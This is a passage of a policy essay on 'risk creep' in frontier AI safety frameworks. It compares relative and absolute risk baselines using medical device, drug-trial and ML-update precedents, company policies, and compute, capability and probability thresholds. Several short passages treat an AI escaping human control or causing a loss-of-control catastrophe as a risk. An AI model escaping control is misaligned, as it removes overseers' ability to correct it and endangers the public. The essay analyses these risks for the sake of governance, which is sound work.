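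A long ancestry is also not a warning sign in itself. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. These counts are too low because the researchers could not identify the predicates in 128 cases. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reports that loose definitions of intended use have let the FDA clear heavily altered or even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. It cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

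The obvious remedy is to require direct evidence for risky devices, and Congress chose it early. It had always intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, a stricter route that requires clinical data, and to use 510(k) only temporarily. In 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing the change. Ardaugh and colleagues found that in December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still use the easier route. The temporary exception had stayed open for decades, so the requirement had done little for hip patients. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist and the senior author on Ardaugh's article, warned in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomized trial.

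The FDA also tried studying devices after they went on sale. In May 2011, the year after the worldwide recall, it ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to run such studies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). Registries worked much better. Australia's registry flagged the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the US clearance. A registry compares an implant with hip replacements in general, so a poor predicate can't make the implant look good. But a registry can only count failures after they happen to patients, which would be too late for an AI catastrophe.

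### Drugs compared with the last drug

Drug trials offer better evidence on compounding because they measure effects. Statisticians call the problem biocreep. When an effective drug already exists for a deadly disease, doctors can't ethically give patients a placebo. Companies may instead run a non-inferiority trial to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one, the comparator, by more than a set margin. This margin corresponds to d. If each drug has to keep only half of the previous drug's effect, the fourth successor may have as little as 6% of the original benefit.

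This is the worst case. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used simulations to see how often anything like it would happen. Each series began with a placebo trial of a good drug, followed by ten trials of new drugs against an approved one. New drugs had to keep half of the comparator's effect. The simulations ran each series 1,000 times under a range of assumptions about how good the new drugs were and how large the trials were. The table gives the worst result for each situation. A drug counts as ineffective if it had almost no benefit.

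| Situation | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| A drug's effect stays the same from trial to trial | up to 6.0% | up to 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | up to 13.3% | up to 3.1% |
| The share of patients who can benefit falls steadily | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |
| The share falls, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the comparator | up to 48% | up to 36% |

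Biocreep was rare as long as a drug's effect stayed constant and analysts used proper statistics. In many settings it never happened. A relative test can therefore remain reliable for ten rounds if most candidates are good and the comparator is still as effective as when researchers first measured it.

In one set of the study's simulations, new drugs were on average a little weaker than the original drug, and no series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. When the researchers instead made new drugs a little weaker than the current standard, so that each generation built on the last, 23% of series led to such an approval, even with correct statistics. AI developers also build on their latest model, though each model need not be less safe than the one before. In the simulations, the series that went wrong tended to be those in which the first trial had overestimated the first drug, so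 the value of a fixed reference depends on how accurately it was first measured.

*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) was less reassuring, finding that the risk can be great even when the comparator's effect is constant. The results differ largely because the studies define failure differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs that barely worked, whereas the later study counted drugs that lost a meaningful part of the standard treatment's effect, which matters for an infection such as pneumonia. Anyone using such a simulation for AI would also have to choose between counting only catastrophic models and counting any model notably worse than the safest one available.

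Margins in real trials are often generous. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 trials. For each trial, they calculated the probability that a treatment that passed was worse than the old treatment, given the trial's size and margin. The median was 56%. That figure depends on their assumption that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse. Under the same assumption, the trials lowered the average share of worse treatments from 69% to 52%, so they filtered out some, but not many.

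It is less clear whether biocreep has actually happened. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for evidence of it for its report *New Drug Approval* (2010). Of 175 applications for new drugs over eight years, the FDA had approved 18 based on non-inferiority trials. The auditors found no evidence of biocreep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). This is mildly reassuring, but 18 approvals is a small number, and the auditors examined how companies designed the trials and how the FDA checked the comparators, without testing the drugs against a placebo again.

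### Poor measurement favors approval

Carelessness can help a company that runs a non-inferiority trial, although in other trials it normally hurts the company, because noise hides the benefit the company is trying to show. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial unable to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. One cause is patients taking the other group's treatment. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients do this, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

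Saturated tests have the same effect on AI models, because two models with perfect scores look equally capable. A developer that must prove its model is no more dangerous than the last therefore has little incentive to replace a saturated test. A weak test can also hide danger under an absolute limit, but a perfect score at least shows that the model has every ability the test covers.

Drug regulators have several remedies. They can compare each new drug with the best one available instead of the latest or the most convenient. They can also tie the margin to the original evidence against placebo, as *A victim of its own progress* recommends for migraine drugs, where several similar products now compete. In the European draft's example, past trials show that the comparator beats placebo by at least 10 points. A new drug that is at most 4 points worse than the comparator then still beats placebo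 by at least 6, provided the comparator works as well as it did in those trials. Scientifically, the best remedy is to include a placebo group in the new trial. That is often unethical, but retesting an old AI model raises no such problem.

GAO found that the FDA had become stricter about which conditions companies could study this way and what evidence it accepted. That may partly explain why the auditors found no biocreep, though they could not separate the effect of stricter rules from luck or a supply of good drugs.

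The European draft also covers cases where no trial of feasible size could rule out a meaningful loss of effect. Under the draft, companies should then admit that they can't demonstrate what the standard requires, rather than choose a looser margin because it is achievable. An AI developer is in the same position when its tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold.

### Comparing with every approved version

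The closest study to AI scale-ups concerns medical software that keeps learning after approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic program. Each update was judged on sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. To pass, an update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. The researchers varied which earlier versions an update had to be compared with.

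| Updates must pass against | Updates slowly get worse: final sensitivity | Updates improve, then alternate between worse and better: final sensitivity | Updates improve fast: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

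In the first scenario, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losing measure alternating from one update to the next. After each pair of updates, the program was worse on both measures. Comparing each update only with the previous version let sensitivity fall by about 7 points. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor also showed a mix of gains and losses. One such trade may be well worth making, but a series of them needs checking against a model older than the immediate predecessor.

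A fixed reference had its own weakness in the second scenario, where the program improved a good deal before some updates began to make it worse. An update could then be much worse than the current version and still pass because it was better than the first. Comparing updates with the current version worked best here because it preserved the earlier gains.

Comparing each update with every approved version did well in both scenarios. When updates were improving quickly, though, the extra tests delayed good ones. Average sensitivity was 75.3%, against 77.1% for comparing with only the last version and 79.0% for approving everything. A loss of about two or four points is small in a simulation where the updates were known to be good, but in medicine it would mean missed diagnoses.

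This policy also limited the number of mistakes across a series of updates. If each of 20 bad updates has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the company an error budget that each test drew on. The expected number of bad approvals could not exceed 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, and the company regained budget only as old tests dropped out of the window. The same approach could limit the total chance of catastrophe over a series of AI releases, if anyone could estimate the chance for each release.

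The guarantee depends on stable conditions. When the researchers made the ranking of versions change over time, so that a bad update sometimes looked good, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for allowing no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that this kind of error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. AI developers can't count on that, because the models and the ways people use them change with each generation.

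Feng and colleagues acknowledged that their own error-limiting policies could not control errors indefinitely without a large loss of accuracy. For regulators who want both lasting control and fast approval of good updates, they suggested that the answer may be to automate only part of the process. Human experts could, for example, carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

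## Choosing what a new model is compared with

Feng and colleagues compared each update only with earlier versions of the same program. An AI developer can also compare a new model with a competitor's model or with what people could do before modern AI existed. The new model's marginal risk depends on which comparison the developer chooses, and that choice alone can decide whether the model passes.

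In a hypothetical test, novices attempt a laboratory procedure needed to make a biological weapon, and 25% succeed when they use a developer's new model with its safeguards switched off. The developer's rule allows a new model to raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points above the rate at the reference point.

| Reference point | Novices who succeed with it | Increase with the new model | Result |
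|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 4% | 21 points | Fail |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 6% | 19 points | Fail |
| Developer's previous model | 21% | 4 points | Pass |
| Most dangerous model on the market | 24% | 1 point | Pass |

The previous model serves as the standard here, even though it would have failed by a wide margin against the tools of 2021. Failing doesn't have to mean shelving the new model, which would pass in every row if safeguards cut the novices' success rate to 8%. The developer would need to add those safeguards to pass under the older reference points, but not under the newer ones.

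The rule counts percentage points because a relative limit would become more lenient as the reference point became more dangerous. A limit of "20% more" would allow about four extra successes per hundred novices if the new model were compared with the previous one, but fewer than one if it were compared with the tools of 2021. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

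### The developer's previous model

Comparing a new model with the previous one measures what one round of development changed. This is usually the most precise comparison available, because the developer can run the same tests on both models. That makes it a good way to notice that a safeguard has weakened, or to decide whether a new version needs a full review.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses comparison with an earlier version to decide when a model needs another assessment. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release. A later version needs another assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable than the last version assessed, and if Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Because Google compares each version with the last one assessed, not the last one released, a series of small gains can together trigger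 another assessment. The second condition depends more on judgment, since Google has to predict what an assessment would find before deciding to do one.

Comparing a new model with the previous one is a much weaker basis for approving a release than comparing it with a fixed baseline, because each approval moves the reference point and the permitted increases in risk compound. Comparison with the previous model also can't reveal a danger that both models share.

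### Competitors' models and other available technology

Comparing a new model with a competitor's measures what the release adds for people who could use the competitor's model instead. The comparison is most reasonable when a would-be attacker could easily switch to that model. The case for it is strongest when the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone can download and run it and its maker can't withdraw the copies.

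*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety policies referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Some of the policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Others make a broader comparison, with the most dangerous technology available from anyone. Microsoft, for example, considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models.

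The baseline risk rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model, so the least careful developer can raise it for everyone. It seldom falls, because downloaded copies remain in circulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own systems or only its competitors'. If it includes the company's own, each release makes that company's next one look safer.

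Other industries also use relative standards, but they tend to compare new systems with the safer existing ones. A European transport principle requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues say that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Whether a comparison with competitors is lenient therefore depends largely on whether the company picks the safest competitor or the most dangerous one.

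Anthropic has made one commitment of the stricter kind, which covers models that cross its threshold for automating research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay development as needed until it does. The commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case.

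### The world before modern AI

Comparing a new model with the world before modern AI shows how much AI has added to a danger in total, including what earlier models added. This works best for dangers with a long record. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes first estimating the risk of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports, case studies and expert review, and then estimating how much the models add. Loss of control over an AI has no such historical baseline, because the risk was zero before capable AI systems existed, so the added risk is the same as the total risk.

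A baseline fixed at a past date doesn't shift, but the choice of date matters. OpenAI's example, 2021, comes before ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's example, the best models of 2023, includes GPT-4. An old baseline also becomes harder to reproduce. To find out what novices could do with the tools of 2021, researchers have to keep them away from the AI answers now built into ordinary search engines. Danger can also increase for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, and researchers who simply compare before and after could attribute part of that increase to the model.

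*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, contrasts this "pre-AI" baseline with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The researchers reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline applied. They were mainly concerned about a shift toward post-AI baselines, under which each model's added risk might look acceptable while the combined risk became unacceptable. In the invented test, a new model at 25% is acceptable because a rival's model is already at 24%, and the rival can then judge its next model against the easier standard of 25%.

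The paper recommends that developers say which baseline they use, be more transparent about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Naming the baseline takes almost no effort, and an auditor can check it immediately. Preparing to reduce the total risk is much harder, because no single company controls it and a company that uses only a post-AI baseline isn't measuring it. The first recommendation had not led to a common standard by April 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* described a mixture of baselines across organizations and warned that absolute risk could grow across the industry without anyone detecting it.

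The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, calls the problem "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Risk creep happens when several models each add too little risk to count as a new danger, but the small additions compound. The Forum also warns that fixed historical standards could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It doubts that developers could sustain such standards without industry-wide or international agreement.

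The Forum left the choice open. It mentions one approach, in which developers commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would keep a company's standards from falling below those of its peers. But if "current" means whatever the peers are doing at the time of each decision, the baseline could still fall as all the companies relax their standards together.

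### How four companies word the comparison

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use both fixed and moving reference points, usually a fixed one to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide what to do about it.

| Company and policy | Reference point for a dangerous ability | Reference point for safeguards or release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for biological and chemical weapons | Includes other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold |
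| Google, April 2026 | A world without generative AI, for misuse | Includes other public models of similar ability |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Best models of 2023, as an example, for novel weapons | Absolute risk, plus competitors' models if industry-wide risk is high |
| Meta, 2025 (since replaced) | Existing tools, including other frontier models | The same, with benefits also considered below the critical level |

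A company can correctly report that a model has crossed a fixed threshold and then accept weaker safeguards because a rival's are even weaker. NASA similarly kept its fail-safe rule but waived it for the booster joints. An auditor who checked only the middle column would miss this risk and conclude that most of these policies resist drift well.

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is "net new", meaning people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the reference point is how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A changing reference point is used later, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, because the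 group also considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about how well those companies protect them.

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no clause about weakening safeguards in response to a rival. When the company added one in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The conditions attached to the clause make it harder to abuse, but a rival's conduct can still influence the standard.

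Google's protocols now depend somewhat less on what its competitors do. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September. It can still treat weaker protections on other public models as a reason its own release would add little risk. For models that could automate AI research, Google's list of factors for judging deployment safeguards omits this comparison, although its security rules still allow it. The distinction makes sense because attackers who already have one dangerous model may gain little from another, while a second AI that escapes control adds to the danger from the first.

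Anthropic's reference to 2023 is only an example, given in a footnote to its threshold for chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a novel weapon that would "otherwise" require one of the world's few leading specialists. The footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to the best AI models as of 2023. Without the footnote, a team that could already get the same help from last year's model might not count as needing the specialist. The neighboring threshold for known weapons, which covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, has no date.

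Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they compare their models with competitors'. Anthropic's risk reports must analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge a significant risk even when the company's own contribution is small. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its conclusion, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

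Anthropic requires extra approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the marginal argument plays a "major role". This is a useful check because the people who want to proceed can't accept the argument by themselves, but its weakness is that it covers only these cases and the policy does not define "major". An auditor could test whether the argument's role is major by removing the comparison with competitors from the report and asking whether the remaining case would still support the decision.

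Meta's 2025 framework had the most permissive wording. It based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and a model counted as critical only if the attack would not happen without that model. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could both avoid the critical label because neither would be essential to the attack. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with one it called more rigorous. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new version adds loss of control to the risks it covers, and Meta will publish reports on its tests and the reasons for its decisions. The announcement does not specify what a new model is compared with.

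### The case for relative comparison

Nobody has a good way to estimate the absolute risk of an AI catastrophe, because such events are rare, depend heavily on circumstances, and leave little data. Williams and colleagues criticize competitor comparisons but still consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general, because a comparison can be meaningful even when the underlying probabilities are unknown. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for organizations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Often no one can score either system against the right answers, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish, or never become known, but the two systems can still be compared directly. Chen, Ma and colleagues also note that people often consider the older system safe by convention. The same assumption about earlier devices failed patients with metal-on-metal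 hips.

The other main argument is that holding back may not lower the total risk. Suppose a rival's model already gives attackers all the help they need for a cyberattack. A developer that blocks the same help spends money and inconveniences honest security researchers, while the attackers use the rival's model. Anthropic goes further in arguing against pausing alone, adding that careful developers who stopped would lose the ability to do safety research. This stronger version of the argument rests on a forecast, because Anthropic conceded in its July 2026 policy that the situation had not yet arisen, though it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

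Companies also have a commercial motive. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that holds itself to a stricter standard than its rivals may lose business to them. Williams and colleagues observe that no company gives this as a reason in its policy. But the pressure gives companies an incentive to judge their rivals' safeguards harshly and their own generously.

### When the total does not stay the same

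Weakening a model's safeguards to match a rival's leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only under fairly strict conditions. Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths. A famous model with weakened safeguards might also help an attacker who had never heard of a lesser-known rival.

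The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use such models, and a second careless company exposes more people. Two models that each carry a 1% risk of loss of control could together carry a risk of nearly 2%.

A company must also establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own and less protected. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had full access to the model but still could not say definitively whether the model had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards. A company knows far less about a rival's model, and under a competitor clause a mistaken judgment could lead it to weaken its own safeguards.

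Critics of marginal risk also object that, with only a few leading developers, each must be responsible for a sizable share of the total risk. Defenders reply that the risks overlap, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose each company has an independent 50% chance of building an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and only the first such AI could cause one, with a 20% chance of doing so. The chance of catastrophe is then 10% with one company, 15% with two and 17.5% with three. Each of the three can truthfully say that withdrawing would lower the risk by only 2.5 percentage points.

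But this reply also shows why marginal risk is a poor measure of the total. The three contributions add up to 7.5 points, which leaves 10 points that no company counts. If the companies also share a flaw because they use similar technology, the withdrawal of any one of them might barely change the total risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

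Others object on moral grounds that one laboratory's carelessness does not excuse another's. Biosecurity researchers do sometimes justify work on a virus by pointing out that many laboratories already study it, but they work under strict regulation. A more practical objection is that a developer can keep each marginal increase in risk small by taking smaller, more frequent steps. Limiting the increase per year instead of per release would close that loophole for a single company but not for the industry, since six companies that each add half a point of risk every three months together add 12 points in a year.

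Some defenders say these objections miss their real argument, which is that their involvement in advanced AI improves the odds of a good outcome, not that it adds little harm. That benefit may be real, but a comparison with a rival's safeguards is no evidence for it. A company that relies on this argument should have to show what its participation has improved, as Anthropic's additional analysis partly requires.

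Marginal analysis also takes the other developers' plans as given. If even a single project is very risky, every developer might prefer that all of them stop but still calculate that stopping alone would achieve little. They can all be correct and still end up with an outcome that none of them wants. Anthropic's duty to report its efforts to encourage regulation at least addresses the other developers' plans, though reporting on lobbying does not make the accompanying model any safer.

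## Setting limits that do not depend on the last model

A developer that compares its next model with its own last one, or with a rival's, can nearly always find that the step is small. An absolute limit avoids the comparison, but it has to be based on something people can measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the computation used in training as a rough guide to what a model can do, and what it can do as a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Capability is closer to the danger than computation is, but harder to measure, and the danger itself is harder still to measure. A developer can also commit to making a full argument that each model is safe, without appealing to earlier models.

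### Limits on training computation

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations). A developer can work out a training run's total in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run, and an auditor can check that total against the company's records, without anyone having to agree on what counts as dangerous.

The compute thresholds now in law trigger duties, and a provider that meets those duties can train as large a model as it likes. EU law presumes a "systemic risk" when a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission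 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶, and their duties include publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

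In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin.

Any such ceiling weakens as developers learn to get more out of the same computation. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run of C operations achieves what would have taken C × gᵗ operations at the start. If efficiency triples each year, a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ operations allows, after two years, models that would once have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations. To keep excluding models of the same capability, legislators would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

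Threefold is close to a widely used estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The table shows where a ceiling of 10²⁶ would have to move to hold capability constant.

| Time for the required computation to halve | Ceiling after two years | Ceiling after five years |
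|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² |

After five years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 200. The lowest is below 10²³, the level that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. A legislature that wrote a schedule of reductions into law would therefore be relying on an uncertain forecast.

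Later work makes the forecast look harder. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured gains to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models improved much more slowly, so a low ceiling like MIRI's may weaken more slowly than a high one. But both studies cover progress only up to 2023. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automating AI research could rapidly accelerate progress. If that happens, a schedule based on the older rate would fall behind. To try to address the cause, the MIRI draft would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, but this research would be much harder to police than large collections of chips.

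Legislators may feel more pressure to raise a compute threshold than to lower it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 2023 threshold of 10²⁵. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Keeping the extra duties for a handful of leading models would mean raising the threshold, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Commission's guidelines describe systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced" models, and which models those are changes over time. If the threshold rises to match the leading models of the day, it will no longer work as an absolute limit.

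A related threshold, used to identify general-purpose models, has already risen from 10²² operations in the Commission's draft guidelines to 10²³ in the final version, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The guidelines also set a relative threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, and each uses 30% of the computation that went into the version it received. If regulators treat the received version as the original each time, the final model has 3.7 times the computation of the one the first company received, but none of the five companies has exceeded the one-third threshold.

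Legislators could instead write the ceiling in effective compute, which would stop the erosion in principle. But someone would have to estimate the efficiency of each developer's unpublished methods, and the limit would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. A count of training operations also leaves out the computation a model uses while working on a task, which can make it more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that compute thresholds are at best an initial filter for deciding which models to examine. That seems right for a company's scale-up decisions. The case for a crude measure is stronger in a treaty, because governments that distrust each other need a limit they can verify.

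### Limits on what a model can do

A capability threshold is closer to the danger, but it is hard to word precisely without losing that connection. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's first safety policy with British government guidance. For autonomous replication, Anthropic had set the boundary at passing at least half of a set of tasks, with a pass defined as succeeding at least one time in ten. Testers using the same tasks could agree on whether a model had crossed that boundary, but they could not say how likely a model just beyond it was to cause a disaster. For misuse, the policy referred to a "significant increase" in catastrophic risk, which is much closer to what people fear, but experts could easily disagree on whether it had happened.

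Some capability thresholds also implicitly compare a model's risk with other risks. Anthropic's provisional wording for a higher level covered models that had become the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues object that this makes the threshold depend on the level of risk from other sources. If advances in biotechnology raised the yearly risk of biological misuse without AI to 10%, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before the threshold applied. If the other risks fell far enough, a model could cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous.

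A threshold that describes only an ability avoids this problem but can become outdated. The same ability becomes less dangerous once software companies fix the flaws it exploits, and more dangerous if more people who want to cause harm gain access to it. A developer may therefore have a good reason to loosen the threshold, but a developer that simply wants to release its model can usually find a similar reason. Even if the wording stays the same, the evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold can weaken, for example when the tests become saturated.

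*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a way to constrain these revisions. The developer, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to serious harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable. Managers use that level, called the capability threshold, for everyday decisions because ability is easier to test than risk.

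A published risk threshold gives the developer something fixed to check a revision against. If Anthropic had published one before it downgraded its replication threshold, it could have shown that the acceptable risk was unchanged and that only its estimate of the danger had changed. Outsiders could then have disputed the estimate. Without a published risk threshold, it is hard to tell whether a company has learned that an ability is less dangerous or has come to tolerate more danger.

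### Limits on the probability of harm

In symbols, a risk threshold has this form:

P(harm ≥ S) ≤ p

Here S is a level of harm, such as 1,000 deaths, and p is the highest acceptable probability of reaching it. The rule must also specify a time period and which causes count. A complete rule might be that a model's yearly chance of helping to cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths must not exceed 1 in 10,000. A regulator can set several pairs, with a lower p for each higher S.

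Other industries have used limits like this for decades. The table gives examples from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and from Anderson-Samways and colleagues.

| Where it applies | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear industry | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
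| Dutch nuclear industry | Accident killing 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year |
| UK safety regulator, 1991 (since tightened tenfold) | Accident killing at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Czech hazardous facilities | Accident killing at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 billion per year |

For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the most lenient maximum is a million times the strictest. Regulators often also set a "broadly acceptable" level about 100 times lower than the maximum. A company that says its limit follows practice in other industries therefore tells readers very little unless it names the industry. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggest taking the limit for the top safety level from the range of maximums, and making the limit for the next level down 100 times lower. They would apply both limits to the risk before safeguards, and would prefer that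 a government or industry body standardize the figures.

They also show that a relative rule can allow far more risk than these limits. By one estimate, the chance of a biological attack killing at least 1,000 people without any help from AI is above 1% a year. A rule that let AI add the same amount of risk would allow 100 times the most lenient maximum.

The categories a risk limit covers need as much attention as its number. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. An AI developer could do the reverse by splitting "misuse" into biological, chemical and cyber misuse and giving each new category the old limit. That would triple the total risk it could accept without changing the number in its policy.

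The greatest difficulty is estimating p for something that has never happened. Researchers also poorly understand why models fail, and governments hold much of the information about who might attack and how. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests breaking a biological attack into stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon, and asking separate assessors about each one. This makes it harder for one biased assessor to decide the result, but small errors can multiply. Suppose there are five stages, and assessors put the chance of getting through each at 10%, given success at the stages before. The chance of completing all five is then 1 in 100,000, which is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the true figure at each stage is 20%, the chance is 32 times as high and more than three times the limit.

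A manager who wanted the model to pass could make slightly optimistic judgments at several stages, each of which could sound reasonable, without falsifying anything. Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder to change how much risk is acceptable later, but it increases the incentive to produce a low estimate. For that reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that, until the methods improve, the estimates should inform decisions but not determine them.

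### Putting a number on confidence

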